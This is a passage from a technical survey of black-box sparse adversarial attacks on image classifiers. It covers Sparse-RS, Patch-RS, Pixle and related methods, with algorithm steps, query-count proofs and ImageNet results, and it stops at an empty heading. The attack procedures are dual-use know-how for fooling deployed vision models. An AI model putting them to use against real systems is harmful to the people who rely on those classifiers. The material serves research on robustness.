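1. Draw $k$ positions at random and give each a random colour from the eight corners of the colour cube. Query the classifier and record the margin.
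2. Pick $q$ of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours. Pick $q$ unchanged pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
3. Query the new image. If its margin is lower than the best so far, keep it. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
4. Stop if the margin is below zero or the queries have run out. If not, return to step 2.

If $M$ is the current pixel set, $A$ the pixels that leave it and $B$ the pixels that enter, the proposal is

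$$M' = (M \setminus A) \cup B, \qquad |A| = |B| = q.$$

The search changes all $k$ pixels from the first query on and gives each a corner colour to make the change large. Croce and colleagues reason that larger changes should lead to a mistake sooner. The search uses the same eight colours as CornerSearch but never tests a pixel alone. A pixel in the set can get a different colour only by leaving the set and coming back in a later swap.

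The number of swapped pixels $q$ starts at 15% of $k$ and falls in steps to 1.5%, but never below one pixel. Large early swaps let the search explore widely, and smaller late swaps keep it from destroying a nearly successful set. Croce and colleagues also tried keeping the share constant. A small share still gave a high success rate but raised the median number of queries, while the largest shares lowered the success rate. The schedule's starting value mattered little over a fairly wide range.

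Greedy acceptance can leave the search stuck at a set of pixels that no likely swap improves. Accepting every swap is much worse, at least in the gradient-guided white-box search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which also swaps pixels in a set of fixed size. With a budget of 50 pixels, accepting every proposal left 9.1 to 24.0 percentage points more of the ImageNet test images correctly classified.

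### One swap by hand

This example uses a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels, all with the value 0.5. With only one channel, the colour cube has two corners, black and white. The classifier gives the clean image a margin of 0.6, and the attacker may change three pixels. For simplicity, the example assumes that the effects of the pixels add up. The table shows how much the margin changes when each pixel turns white; turning it black has the opposite effect.

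| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Row 2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Row 3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Row 4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The attacker cannot see this table. Suppose he starts with three random pixels, white at row 1, column 2 (−0.2), white at row 2, column 4 (+0.2) and black at row 4, column 1 (−0.2). The first query returns a margin of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4.

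The program proposes to restore the pixel at row 4, column 1 and turn the one at row 1, column 4 white. The first change raises the margin by 0.2 and the second by 0.3, so the margin goes from 0.4 to 0.9 and the program discards the proposal. Next it proposes to restore the pixel at row 2, column 4 and turn the one at row 4, column 4 white. These changes lower the margin by 0.2 and 0.4, from 0.4 to −0.2, so the classifier is wrong after three queries.

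The second proposal was somewhat lucky. Of the 78 possible swaps from the starting set (three pixels to restore, 13 to add and two colours), 31 lower the margin and five fool the classifier immediately. The search can also reject a useful change. Adding black at row 1, column 1 would by itself lower the margin by 0.1, but if it replaces the white pixel at row 1, column 2, the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the program rejects the swap. Each query returns one number for the whole set, which doesn't show which half of the swap raised the margin.

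### Moving and repainting a patch

The patch version, Patch-RS, has to find a position for the square and colours for all of its pixels. It starts with a black patch on which the program paints 1,000 overlapping squares of random size and corner colour. After that, each query tests one of two changes:

- In a repainting step, the program fills a random square inside the patch with one random corner colour.
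- In a move, it shifts the patch with everything painted on it by a random number of rows and columns.

For untargeted attacks, the program alternates four repainting steps with one move of the patch. It again keeps a change only if the margin falls, and both kinds of step shrink over time. Near the end of the search, it repaints single pixels in one colour channel at a time. The table lists the step sizes calculated from the published schedules for a limit of 10,000 queries and a 20 by 20 patch.

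| Queries used | Pixels swapped, $k=50$ | Pixels swapped, $k=150$ | Side of repainted square | Largest move of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 166 |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 163 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 143 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 84 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 17 |

Croce and colleagues tried several ratios of moves to repainting steps. With nine moves for every repainting step, Patch-RS succeeded on 76.8% of images against VGG, compared with 87.8% at the ratio they chose. Equal numbers of each did almost as well as the chosen ratio. The search therefore needs to use a good share of its queries on colours, because most of what a patch attacker can vary is colour.

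The other improvements over plain Square Attack steps were small. Starting from painted squares instead of stripes and adding the single-channel steps raised the success rate from 85.6% to 87.8% on VGG and from 78.5% to 79.5% on ResNet. The gain on ResNet was no larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

### Fifty scattered pixels against a patch of 400

Croce and colleagues ran their main tests on 500 ImageNet validation images and two normally trained networks, VGG-16 with batch normalisation and ResNet-50. Untargeted attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The means and medians below include failed attacks. The last row is for Frame-RS, a third version of the search that repaints a border of fixed width.

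| Untargeted attack | Pixels | VGG: success | Mean queries | Median | ResNet: success | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Scattered pixels | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Patch-RS, 20 by 20 | 400 | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| Frame-RS, 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | 90.2% | 2,366 | 763 | 94.0% | 1,992 | 588 |

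With 50 pixels, an eighth of the patch's 400, the scattered attack succeeded more often than the patch attack and used well under half as many queries on average. With 150 pixels, it fooled both networks on every image, and on VGG it used less than a tenth as many queries on average as the patch attack. Half of these attacks on VGG succeeded within 25 queries, when the program was still swapping more than 20 pixels at a time.

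Under the rules of the two attacks, either could have done better. The scattered attacker can change only 50 pixels, too few to copy a 400-pixel patch. The patch attacker cannot change most sets of 50 scattered pixels, because they don't fit inside the patch.

The success rates correspond to robust errors of 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet for 50 scattered pixels, so after the attack VGG still classified nine of the 500 images correctly and ResNet 21. Combining the two measures gives roughly 375 and 390 images classified correctly before the attack.

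Failures account for much of the difference in mean queries. On VGG, the patch attack failed on 12.2% of images, and these failures, counted at 10,000 queries each, contribute 1,220 of its mean of 2,160 queries. Without failures, the means on VGG are about 1,070 queries for the patch and 510 for the 50 scattered pixels. On ResNet, they are about 950 and 670. These figures probably understate the scattered attack's advantage, because its successes include more of the hard images.

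Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between the two attacks, which are 10 points on VGG and 15 on ResNet. Over ten random seeds, the success rate with 50 scattered pixels averaged 97.4% on VGG and 94.6% on ResNet, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 points. The patch attack's standard deviations over five seeds were 0.7 and 1.4 points. The widely quoted mean of 171 queries for 150 pixels on VGG came from a slightly lucky run, since the average over ten seeds was 193.

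Another advantage of the comparison is that the same people built both searches and ran them on the same networks, with the same limit and loss.

Still, Croce and colleagues did not design the study to compare scattered pixels with patches. The results are in separate tables, and the main tables give robust error for scattered pixels but success rate for patches. The success rates and query counts for scattered pixels are in the appendix. The study does not compare the two attacks image by image, or test them under the same limit on the number of changed pixels. Each search also has its own proposals and tuned settings, so part of the gap may reflect a weaker patch search rather than any weakness of patches.

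The experiment was also limited to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which date from 2014 and 2015. It did not test transformers, which divide an image into blocks and might respond differently to compact and scattered changes.

Gupta and colleagues later listed a 93.6% success rate for Patch-RS on ResNet-50 with larger patches, which covered 2% of the image. The attack was limited to 10,000 queries and used 1,408 on average. These patches contain about 1,000 pixels, but the result is still slightly worse than the original one for 50 scattered pixels. The two results may be based on different images.

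The frame results show that an attacker doesn't need to cover the object. A border two pixels wide fooled ResNet about as often as 50 scattered pixels did, but it changed 35 times as many pixels and needed more queries. The border also fooled ResNet much more often than the patch did, though it covered more than four times the area.

### Learned patches, CornerSearch and white-box attacks

Croce and colleagues ran several earlier attacks under the same two constraints. For scattered pixels, the strongest white-box attack among these was PGD<sub>0</sub>, which Croce and Hein had introduced together with CornerSearch. It takes a gradient step on all pixels, keeps the $k$ pixel changes that leave the image closest to the result of that step, and resets the rest. For patches, they used LOAP, a white-box attack by Rao, Stutz and Schiele that alternates gradient steps on the patch's colours with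 small changes to its position.

They also made black-box versions of both by estimating the gradient. The program queries the classifier once with a small random pattern added to the image and once with the same pattern subtracted, then uses the difference between the two losses to judge whether the pattern points in a useful direction.

| Constraint and measure | Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
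| 50 scattered pixels, robust error | Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| | PGD<sub>0</sub>, white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| | CornerSearch, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| | PGD<sub>0</sub>, estimated gradient | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| 20 by 20 patch, success rate | Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| | LOAP, white-box | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| | LOAP, estimated gradient | 55.1% | 40.6% |
| | TPA, one patch | 46.1% | 49.0% |

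CornerSearch did worse than Sparse-RS even with 60 times as many queries, although its figures come from only 100 images and a fixed budget of 50 pixels doesn't suit it particularly well. The gap in queries is still large enough to settle the question left open in 2019. Small sets of pixels that fool a large-image classifier are common enough to find with a few hundred queries, if the search evaluates whole sets.

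The poor result for TPA is less informative, because here it had one patch covering 0.8% of the image, while Yang and colleagues had allowed up to eight patches of 2% each. Yang and colleagues supplied the settings for this test, 25 steps with batches of 400 queries, so the policy could be updated at most 25 times. The experiment shows that random search is much better with one small patch and 10,000 queries, but not that a learned policy is a bad idea in general.

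With scattered pixels, random search beat the white-box attack, which could compute gradients, by 11 points on VGG and nearly 15 on ResNet, but the white-box attack did better with patches. Gradient steps work well once a patch has a position, because its colours can change gradually, whereas the choice of scattered positions can't.

LOAP's 98.3% success rate on VGG also shows that a working patch existed for almost every image. If both attacks were tested on the same images, Patch-RS failed to find a working patch for at least 10.5% of them. Much of the patch's disadvantage on VGG therefore comes from how hard it is to find good colours without gradients, and a better black-box search could in principle reduce it. On ResNet, the white-box LOAP reached only 82.2%, so it is unclear whether the remaining images had no working patch or LOAP also failed to find one.

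Croce and colleagues claimed that their scattered attack outperformed all white-box and black-box attacks. This was true of the untargeted attacks they tested, but some of the white-box ones were weak. JSMA-CE, an adapted saliency attack, reached a robust error of 42.6% on VGG with exact gradients and 49.6% with estimated ones. The exact-gradient version probably did worse because it built a single set of pixels, while the estimated-gradient version tried a new set every ten queries.

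By 2026 the claim no longer held on a standard ResNet-50. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, with 50 pixels, a newer white-box attack, sparse PGD, left 3.7% of images correctly classified, compared with 5.3% for Sparse-RS. The original figure for Sparse-RS was 4.2%, so this independent test on 1,000 images came close to reproducing it.

### Chosen classes and patches for every image

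Targeted attacks are harder, and Croce and colleagues gave them larger budgets. With 150 scattered pixels and up to 100,000 queries, the search made VGG predict a randomly chosen class for 98.2% of images and ResNet for 95.6%. With a 40 by 40 patch (1,600 pixels) and up to 50,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 72.7% of images for VGG and 55.6% for ResNet.

These figures are hard to compare directly because the limits differ. But after 20,000 queries, the scattered-pixel attack had already reached a success rate of about 90% on VGG and 80% on ResNet, well above the patch attack's final result, with fewer than half the queries and less than a tenth of the pixels. TPA, again limited to one patch, reached the chosen class on only about 5% of images.

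Croce and colleagues also tested universal patches, but no scattered equivalent. A universal patch, like the printed toaster sticker of 2017, is meant to work on any image, so the attacker can prepare it once and then use it without further queries. To make one, they ran the search on 30 images at a time to lower the sum of the target-class losses, with the patch at a random position in each image. They replaced the images and positions every 10,000 steps. The search took 100,000 steps of 30 queries each, or three million queries.

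The resulting patches measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. On new images and at random positions, they made VGG predict the chosen class 70.8% of the time and ResNet 30.4%, averaged over ten target classes. Success depended heavily on the class. On ResNet, a patch for "digital clock" worked 92.5% of the time, while one for "colobus", a kind of monkey, never worked. Patches made with gradients on one network succeeded at most 3.3% of the time on the other.

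## Why scattered pixels can need fewer queries than a patch

In Croce and colleagues' experiments, changing 50 scattered pixels worked better than changing a 400-pixel patch. This may be because more images have a set of scattered pixels that can fool the classifier, or because a search finds such a set more easily than a successful patch.

### Every patch is also a pixel set

At equal $k$, scattered pixels have the advantage in principle. If $P_k$ contains every image that a $k$-pixel patch can produce and $S_k$ every image that $k$ scattered pixels can produce, then

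$$P_k \subseteq S_k \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \min_{x' \in S_k} m(x') \le \min_{x' \in P_k} m(x').$$

With unlimited queries, the scattered attack therefore never does worse at equal $k$. Defenders can use the same inclusion, since a proof that no change to any 25 pixels can alter the prediction also covers every 5 by 5 patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) starts from a defence with this kind of proof. The guarantees that defence gave against patches were poor in practice, because it also has to withstand changes to all the sets of 25 pixels that no patch attacker could use.

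The inequality compares the best image in each set, and those images may be hard to find. Suppose one patch in a thousand works on some image, but only one scattered set in a billion does. An attacker who guesses at random will succeed much sooner with patches, even if there are far more successful scattered sets in total. The inequality also doesn't apply when 50 scattered pixels are compared with a 400-pixel patch.

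Counting the candidates doesn't settle the matter either. If every changed pixel takes one of the eight corner colours, the numbers for a 224 by 224 image are

$$\binom{50176}{50} \cdot 8^{50} \approx 10^{216} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 205^2 \cdot 8^{400} \approx 10^{366}$$

for 50 scattered pixels and a 20 by 20 patch. The patch has far more candidates, because the colours of 400 pixels outweigh the choice of positions. It would be tempting to conclude that this is why the patch attack was slower. But 150 scattered pixels allow about $10^{578}$ candidates, more than either, and the search was fastest there. Ten thousand queries cover a negligible share of any of these spaces, so the attacker depends on each answer pointing him towards a better candidate.

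### Judging one swap at a time

Suppose that changing pixel $i$ lowers the margin by a fixed amount $g_i$, whatever happens to the other pixels. For a pixel set $M$ the margin is then

$$m(M) = m_0 - \sum_{i \in M} g_i,$$

where $m_0$ is the margin of the clean image. Replacing pixel $p$ with pixel $q$ changes the margin by $g_p - g_q$, and the other $k-1$ pixels drop out of the calculation. One query is enough to judge the swap, and a swap that helped still helps after every later one. The search cannot get stuck either. As long as some pixel outside the set has a larger gain than one inside it, exchanging the two lowers the margin.

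If ten pixels instead lowered the margin only when all ten had changed, changing nine would score no better than changing none, and the attacker would have to guess the whole combination.

Croce and colleagues calculated how many queries the search needs when the effects of separate changes add up. They assume a linear classifier with two classes and $d$ features that can only be 0 or 1, so there is one way to change each feature. Flipping a feature adds a fixed weight to the loss, and the best attack flips the $k$ features with the smallest weights. A white-box attacker can read these weights from the gradient, while a black-box attacker could measure them one at a time with about $d$ queries. Random search can use fewer queries if the attacker accepts any $k$ of the $m$ best features.

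Let the search swap one feature per query, and suppose that $i$ of its $k$ features are already among the $m$ best. To get to $i+1$, it has to remove one of the $k-i$ others and bring in one of the $m-i$ good features still outside. This happens with probability

$$P(i \to i+1) = \frac{k-i}{k} \cdot \frac{m-i}{d-k}.$$

The number of good features never falls, because trading a good one for a worse one raises the loss and the search rejects it. The expected wait for each step is one divided by its probability. Adding up the waits, from no good features to $k$ of them, gives the expected number of queries $T$ in Croce and colleagues' Proposition 4.1:

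$$T = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{k}{k-i} \cdot \frac{d-k}{m-i}.$$

They also show that, for $m > k$, $T$ is always less than $k(d-k)(2 + \ln k)/(m-k)$.

When $m$ is much larger than $k$, the sum is roughly $\frac{d}{m}\,k\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k\right)$. The part after the fraction $d/m$ is the solution to the coupon collector's problem, the average number of random cards someone must buy to complete a set of $k$. Here it is the average number of draws needed to hit each of the $k$ places in the pixel set at least once. The sum is multiplied by $d/m$ because only one in every $d/m$ proposed newcomers is good enough.

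For an ImageNet-size image with one possible change per pixel, $d = 50{,}176$. With $k = 50$ and $m = 5{,}000$, the bound is about 3,000 queries and the exact sum is about 2,270. The first good pixel takes 10 queries on average, and the last takes 506 because the search picks the pixel to remove at random and only one of the 50 still needs replacing. The set contains 25 good pixels after about 340 queries. The next table gives the exact sum for other values of $m$.

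| The search accepts any 50 of the best | Share of all pixels | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 4,070,000 |
| 500 | 1% | 24,500 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 2,270 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 450 |

An attacker who needs exactly the best 50 pixels would use far fewer queries by measuring all 50,176 one by one than by searching randomly. Random search takes fewer queries once any 50 of the best 265 or so would be enough. Its efficiency therefore depends on the image having many good enough pixels, which the theory does not establish.

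### Stopping when enough pixels help

Proposition 4.1 implies that the attack slows down as $k$ grows, because the search has more places to fill. In practice, the attack became faster when its budget rose from 50 to 150 pixels. The attacker only needs enough good pixels to bring the margin below zero, so some of the changed pixels can be poor choices.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* builds this into a similar model. An image has $N$ pixels, of which $\gamma$ are helpful. Each helpful pixel in the set lowers the margin by the same amount $a$, and the others do nothing:

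$$m(S) = m_0 - a\,|S \cap \mathcal{H}|,$$

where $S$ is the set of changed pixels and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of helpful ones. The attack succeeds once $S$ contains $r$ helpful pixels. Like Croce and colleagues' search, this one swaps a single pixel per step, drawn at random, and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. If it starts with $j_0$ helpful pixels, Proposition 2 gives the expected number of steps as

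$$\sum_{j=j_0}^{r-1} \frac{k}{k-j} \cdot \frac{N-k}{\gamma-j}.$$

The terms are those of Proposition 4.1 with different letters, but the sum stops at $r$ helpful pixels instead of going on to $k$.

The paper's example uses an image with 1,024 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, of which 50 are helpful to the attack. The attack can change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. If it starts from a set with no helpful pixels, finding the first takes about 20 steps. Finding the tenth takes about 45 steps after the ninth, and finding all ten takes about 300 in total.

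Proposition 1 is about attacks that accept every step, as many gradient-based attacks do. According to its first part, the gradient's prediction for a full change of one pixel can be off by up to $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of channels and $\lambda$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. If no pixel's predicted gain exceeds this possible error, the gradient cannot guarantee that any single step lowers the margin.

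The second part assumes that the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful, so each set the attack tries is no better than a random guess. A successful set of 20 must contain at least ten helpful pixels. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten pixels out of 20, and any given ten are all helpful with probability at most $(50/1024)^{10}$, about $7.7 \times 10^{-14}$. The chance of success is therefore at most $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per step, or one success in about $7 \times 10^7$ steps.

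A search that keeps the pixel changes that help takes 300 steps, compared with 70 million for one that doesn't. This difference shows how much a search gains by building on its successes, which may be harder for a patch search. It doesn't measure the advantage of scattered pixels over patches, because both searches scatter their pixels.

The same formula can explain why a larger pixel budget saves queries. Suppose that 5,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels are helpful and that the attack needs 30 of them. A random set of 50 pixels contains five helpful ones on average, and the search then takes about 400 more steps. A random set of 150 contains 15 on average, and the search takes about 180 more. The larger set starts closer to the required 30, and the search is less likely to drop a helpful pixel when swapping in a new one. The real attack also needs fewer queries with a larger budget, but the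 figures of 5,000 and 30 are invented, so any closer agreement would be a coincidence.

### How nearly the effects add up

The model describes a real network only if the effects of different pixels are close to additive. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. It stopped a search just before its 1,000th step, on images where the search had not yet fooled the network, and measured how much the margin changed after adding one pixel to the current set, after removing one, and after doing both at once (a swap). If effects are additive, the first two changes sum to the third. The correlation between that sum and the actual effect of the swap was 0.95 on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.98 to 1.00 on the others, including 0.99 on a standard ResNet-50.

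These results support additivity much better than linearity, which Croce and colleagues assume. They point out that most modern networks are piecewise linear, so their result should hold approximately near the original image, but a pixel that changes from black to white is not close to its original value. On the standard ResNet-50, the correlation between the gradient's prediction for a new pixel and the pixel's true effect was slightly negative (−0.21). Earlier work had some success treating the classifier as nearly linear. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) presented a white-box attack that relies on the low mean curvature of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. But a boundary that is nearly flat on average can still bend sharply along the directions of single pixels.

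The proof of Proposition 4.1 uses only the fact that each change contributes a fixed amount, so it doesn't require linearity.

Judging from these measurements, about 5% of random single swaps on the standard ResNet-50 would lower the margin at that stage of the search, if effects are additive. This estimate uses the gradient to choose the new pixel's colour, and the share would be somewhat lower with a random colour. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the share was only 0.2%.

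A correlation near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. On that CIFAR-10 network, removing a random pixel from the set raises the margin by 2.4 on average. If most new pixels do little, the effect of a swap is largely the effect of the removal, and the two sides of the comparison will agree almost automatically. The test also changes only one or two pixels and keeps the rest of the set fixed, so it doesn't show that a pixel's contribution stays the same over hundreds of swaps, as the model assumes. Half of Croce and colleagues' 50-pixel attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded within 150 queries, so images still classified correctly after nearly 1,000 steps are probably harder to attack than most.

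In older work, Croce and Hein measured the effect of changing pixels in the clean image one at a time. Their CornerSearch attack relied only on these measurements and succeeded on 93% of large images, which would be surprising if pixels worked mainly in combination. However, the number of pixels changed in the successful attacks varied from image to image, and extra pixels may have made up for combinations that had less effect than expected.

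*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyzes pairs of pixels exactly, using a program called DeepCheck that treats pixel values as unknowns and checks whether any values would change the prediction. On one image, changing one pixel was enough. DeepCheck then tried all 741 pairs among the 39 pixels it ranked as most important, and 93 pairs worked. These included all 38 pairs containing the pixel that worked alone. The other 55 pairs were made up of pixels that failed individually. They may have worked because the pixels interact, or because their separate effects add up. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and two pixels lower it by 0.3 each, neither is enough alone but both together are. The test records only whether a pair succeeded, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

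### A patch in the same model

The additive model can be extended to a patch, which none of these calculations includes. The numbers in this illustration are all invented. The image again has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the attack needs 10 of the helpful ones to succeed. One attacker can change 25 scattered pixels, and the other can change a single 5 by 5 patch, which fits in 784 positions. Both get the best colour for every pixel they change.

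The scattered search takes about 277 steps when it starts from a set with no helpful pixels. The positions of the helpful pixels don't affect this number, because the search draws its proposals evenly from the whole image.

The patch attack's success depends heavily on how the helpful pixels are arranged. If they are spread at random, an average patch covers 1.2 of them. The probability that any of the 784 positions covers ten is less than one in 5,000, so the attack nearly always fails, however many queries it can make. If the same 50 pixels instead form a block five rows high and ten columns wide, away from the edges of the image, sixty patch positions cover at least ten of them. An attacker who tries positions at random then finds one after about 13 queries, roughly a twentieth of what the scattered-pixel attack needs.

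Assuming the colours are already known makes the patch search look easier than it is. In a real attack, Patch-RS has to find the colours as well, and they move with the patch. Suppose the patch has lowered the margin by 0.3 after many repainting steps. At another position it could lower the margin by 0.6 after similar work, but its current colours were chosen for the old position and lower the margin by only 0.1 at the new one, so the search rejects the move. The better the colours fit the current position, the harder it is for the search to move the patch. This can happen even if the effects of pixels are perfectly additive. A scattered search avoids the problem because it gives each new pixel a new colour and leaves the colours of the remaining pixels unchanged.

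Moving a patch also gives the attacker less precise information than swapping one scattered pixel for another. Shifting a 20 by 20 patch by 20 rows or more restores 400 pixels and covers 400 others, and the query returns a single number for all 800 changes. A swap changes only two pixels. Repainting a small part of the patch gives similarly precise information, but it can improve only the pixels that the patch already covers.

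This fits Croce and colleagues' results on VGG, where a white-box attack found working patches for more images than Patch-RS did. But some connected changes, such as Gupta and colleagues' thin rectangles, are not hard to find.

### Where the influential pixels lie

Real images probably fall between the two extremes of the illustration. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su tested whether vulnerable pixels have vulnerable neighbours. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, which worked in 1,638 cases on a ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet, a much smaller network. They then repeated each successful change on a random one of the eight adjacent pixels and, separately, on a random pixel anywhere in the image.

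| Where the same change is made | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| An adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

A neighbour of a successful pixel was seven to ten times as likely to work as a random pixel. Vargas and Su explain this by receptive fields, the small windows of the image from which each unit in a convolutional layer computes its value. Neighbouring pixels fall into many of the same windows, so changing either one can have much the same effect. They conclude that the receptive field is vulnerable, rather than the individual pixel.

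This is the clearest evidence that vulnerable pixels cluster, and so the best reason to expect patches to do well, but the attack still failed on two thirds of the neighbouring pixels. The experiment tested only adjacent pixels, so it doesn't show how large the vulnerable areas are or how many an image has. If an image has several small clusters far apart, a scattered attack would work better than a patch, which can cover only one of them.

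Even when neighbouring pixels work equally well as substitutes, their effects may not add up when both change. If two pixels act through the same receptive fields, changing the second may add little after the first has changed, or the two changes may reinforce each other. Square Attack gives some reason to expect reinforcement, since its square steps needed far fewer queries than steps that scattered the same number of pixels, though it made only small changes to each pixel. The additivity measurements don't settle this for patches, where every pixel has close neighbours that have also changed. Two random pixels in a 224 by 224 image are about 117 pixels apart on average, so the swaps in that test probably paired mostly distant pixels.

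Vargas and Su also drew propagation maps, which show how far a changed pixel alters the output of each layer. Averaged over 318 successful attacks on the ResNet, the maps show the changed pixels mostly near the centre of the image. In the 682 failed attacks, they were further out and more evenly spread. This may be partly because the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs tend to be in the middle. Strong influence did not guarantee success. In one failed attack, the change spread through the network about as strongly as in a successful one but lowered the classifier's confidence only from 100% to 99%.

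Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, used a problem simple enough to test every pixel. Each black-and-white image contains a single line through the centre, and the network has to decide whether the line's angle is between 0 and 40 degrees. They trained 75 small networks on every possible image until none made a mistake, then flipped each pixel of every image in turn. All of the networks had vulnerable pixels, but only in images whose angle was close to 0 or 40 degrees. These pixels clustered in certain regions, often some distance from the line. However, the maps showing these regions combine many images, so a region could appear vulnerable even if each image had only one vulnerable pixel there.

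A patch is at a disadvantage when some influential pixels lie away from the object, because it can't cover both unless they are close together. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) shows a white-box attack both with freely chosen pixels and with pixels that must form groups. In most of the pictured examples, the grouped changes cover the parts of the object that matter most for its class. The free pixels sometimes lie elsewhere, which the paper attributes to the algorithm finding pixels off the object that did more to cause a mistake. A few pictures can't show how common this is, but the success of adversarial frames also suggests that pixels away from the object can be influential.

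The locations of an attack's changes don't reliably show which pixels influence the classifier. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) compares the average positions of several attacks' changes with those of the objects, and observes that most attacks search the whole image regardless of its content. If an attack spreads its changes everywhere, many of them may have little effect. Finding the influential pixels requires measuring the effect of changing each pixel in the same image, including pixels no attack would change, as the first phase of CornerSearch does.

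## 2022 to 2024: searches that reuse earlier answers

When Sparse-RS rejects a swap, it goes back to the previous image and keeps no record of the pixels it tried, so it may propose the same swap again. Between 2022 and 2024, several researchers tried to learn more from each query than random swaps allow. Most took the replacement colours from a ready-made image, so they only had to search for which pixels to change.

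### Pixle: copying pixels within the image

In *Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022), the ready-made image is the one under attack. The attack is score-based and lowers the probability of the true class by copying some of the image's pixels to other places:

1. Pick a random block of neighbouring pixels, usually 3 by 3, as the source patch.
2. Draw a random destination in the image for each of its nine pixels and copy the pixel's colour there. The source patch itself stays as it was.
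3. Query the classifier.
4. Repeat this up to 50 times, always from the same starting image, and keep only the copy that lowered the probability most.
5. Start the next round from the image with that copy. Stop when the classifier is wrong, or after 100 rounds.

Pixle copies colours from a patch to pixels that may lie anywhere in the image, so it is a scattered-pixel attack. It sets no fixed limit on how many pixels it changes. Each round changes up to nine more, and the program never deliberately restores any, so an image that is hard to attack may end up with 900 changed pixels after 5,000 queries.

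Ponponi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with three sizes of source patch:

| Source patch | VGG-16: success | Mean queries | Mean pixels | ResNet-50: success | Mean queries | Mean pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 95.6% | 1,194 | 24 | 94.5% | 1,417 | 29 |
| 3 by 3 | 99.0% | 519 | 99 | 98.0% | 341 | 156 |
| 5 by 5 | 99.5% | 339 | 184 | 99.5% | 223 | 286 |

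Two of the ResNet-50 rows don't fit the algorithm. With a 3 by 3 source, changing 156 pixels takes about 17 rounds, or more than 800 queries, not the 341 listed. The 5 by 5 row has the same problem. The VGG-16 figures are consistent, so they are safer to use.

On CIFAR-10, Pixle with a 3 by 3 source fooled a ResNet on every image, with 119 queries and 27 changed pixels on average. Ponponi and colleagues found that Pixle succeeded more often than the one-pixel attack and ScratchThat on every network they tested. They did not compare it with Sparse-RS, which looks stronger. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled a VGG-16 with batch normalisation on every image after 171 queries on average, while Pixle with a 5 by 5 source used more pixels and about twice as many queries. The 24 pixels in the first row are an average, so they are not directly comparable with a budget of 50. Pixle could change up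 to 100 pixels on a hard image in that test.

Pixle worked better when it kept only the best of 50 copies than when it accepted every improvement. On a CIFAR-10 network, with one-pixel copies and up to 100 rounds, keeping the best copy succeeded on 98.2% of images after 199 queries on average. Accepting every improvement succeeded on 94.3%, even with a limit of 10,000 queries, and changed twice as many pixels. Choosing carefully may help because Pixle, unlike Sparse-RS, cannot replace a poorly chosen pixel later. Pixle later served as a baseline for a learned attack.

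### Making a successful change smaller

Most of these searches stop at the first misclassified image. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, use all the remaining queries to make the change smaller. Their attack shifts each channel of a chosen pixel by −1, 0 or +1, within the valid range, so a channel either keeps its value or goes to one end of the scale. It compares two candidates by three rules:

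- If only one of them fools the classifier, that one is better.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss is better.
- If both do, the one with the smaller L2 norm is better. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared channel changes.

A pixel whose three shifts are all 0 has not changed, so the last rule also tends to reduce the number of changed pixels.

With 150 pixels and 5,000 queries, the attack fooled a normally trained ImageNet ResNet on 97.6% of 1,000 images and changed 131 pixels on average. A version of Sparse-RS with the same three rules reached 96.9% with 134 pixels. The difference in success is too small to mean much. The clearer gain was in the size of the change, 38.9 against 59.1 on the paper's L2 measure. (With channel values between 0 and 1, the L2 norm of a 150-pixel change cannot exceed about 21, so these may be squared norms.)

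The method comes from evolutionary computation, but its population has only two members, and it performed just as well without crossover. The attack is therefore close to Sparse-RS with a different rule for accepting changes. It offers little benefit to an attacker who only wants a misclassification. It helps if the attacker also wants a less visible change, but it always uses the full 5,000 queries.

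### What a label-only attacker cannot see

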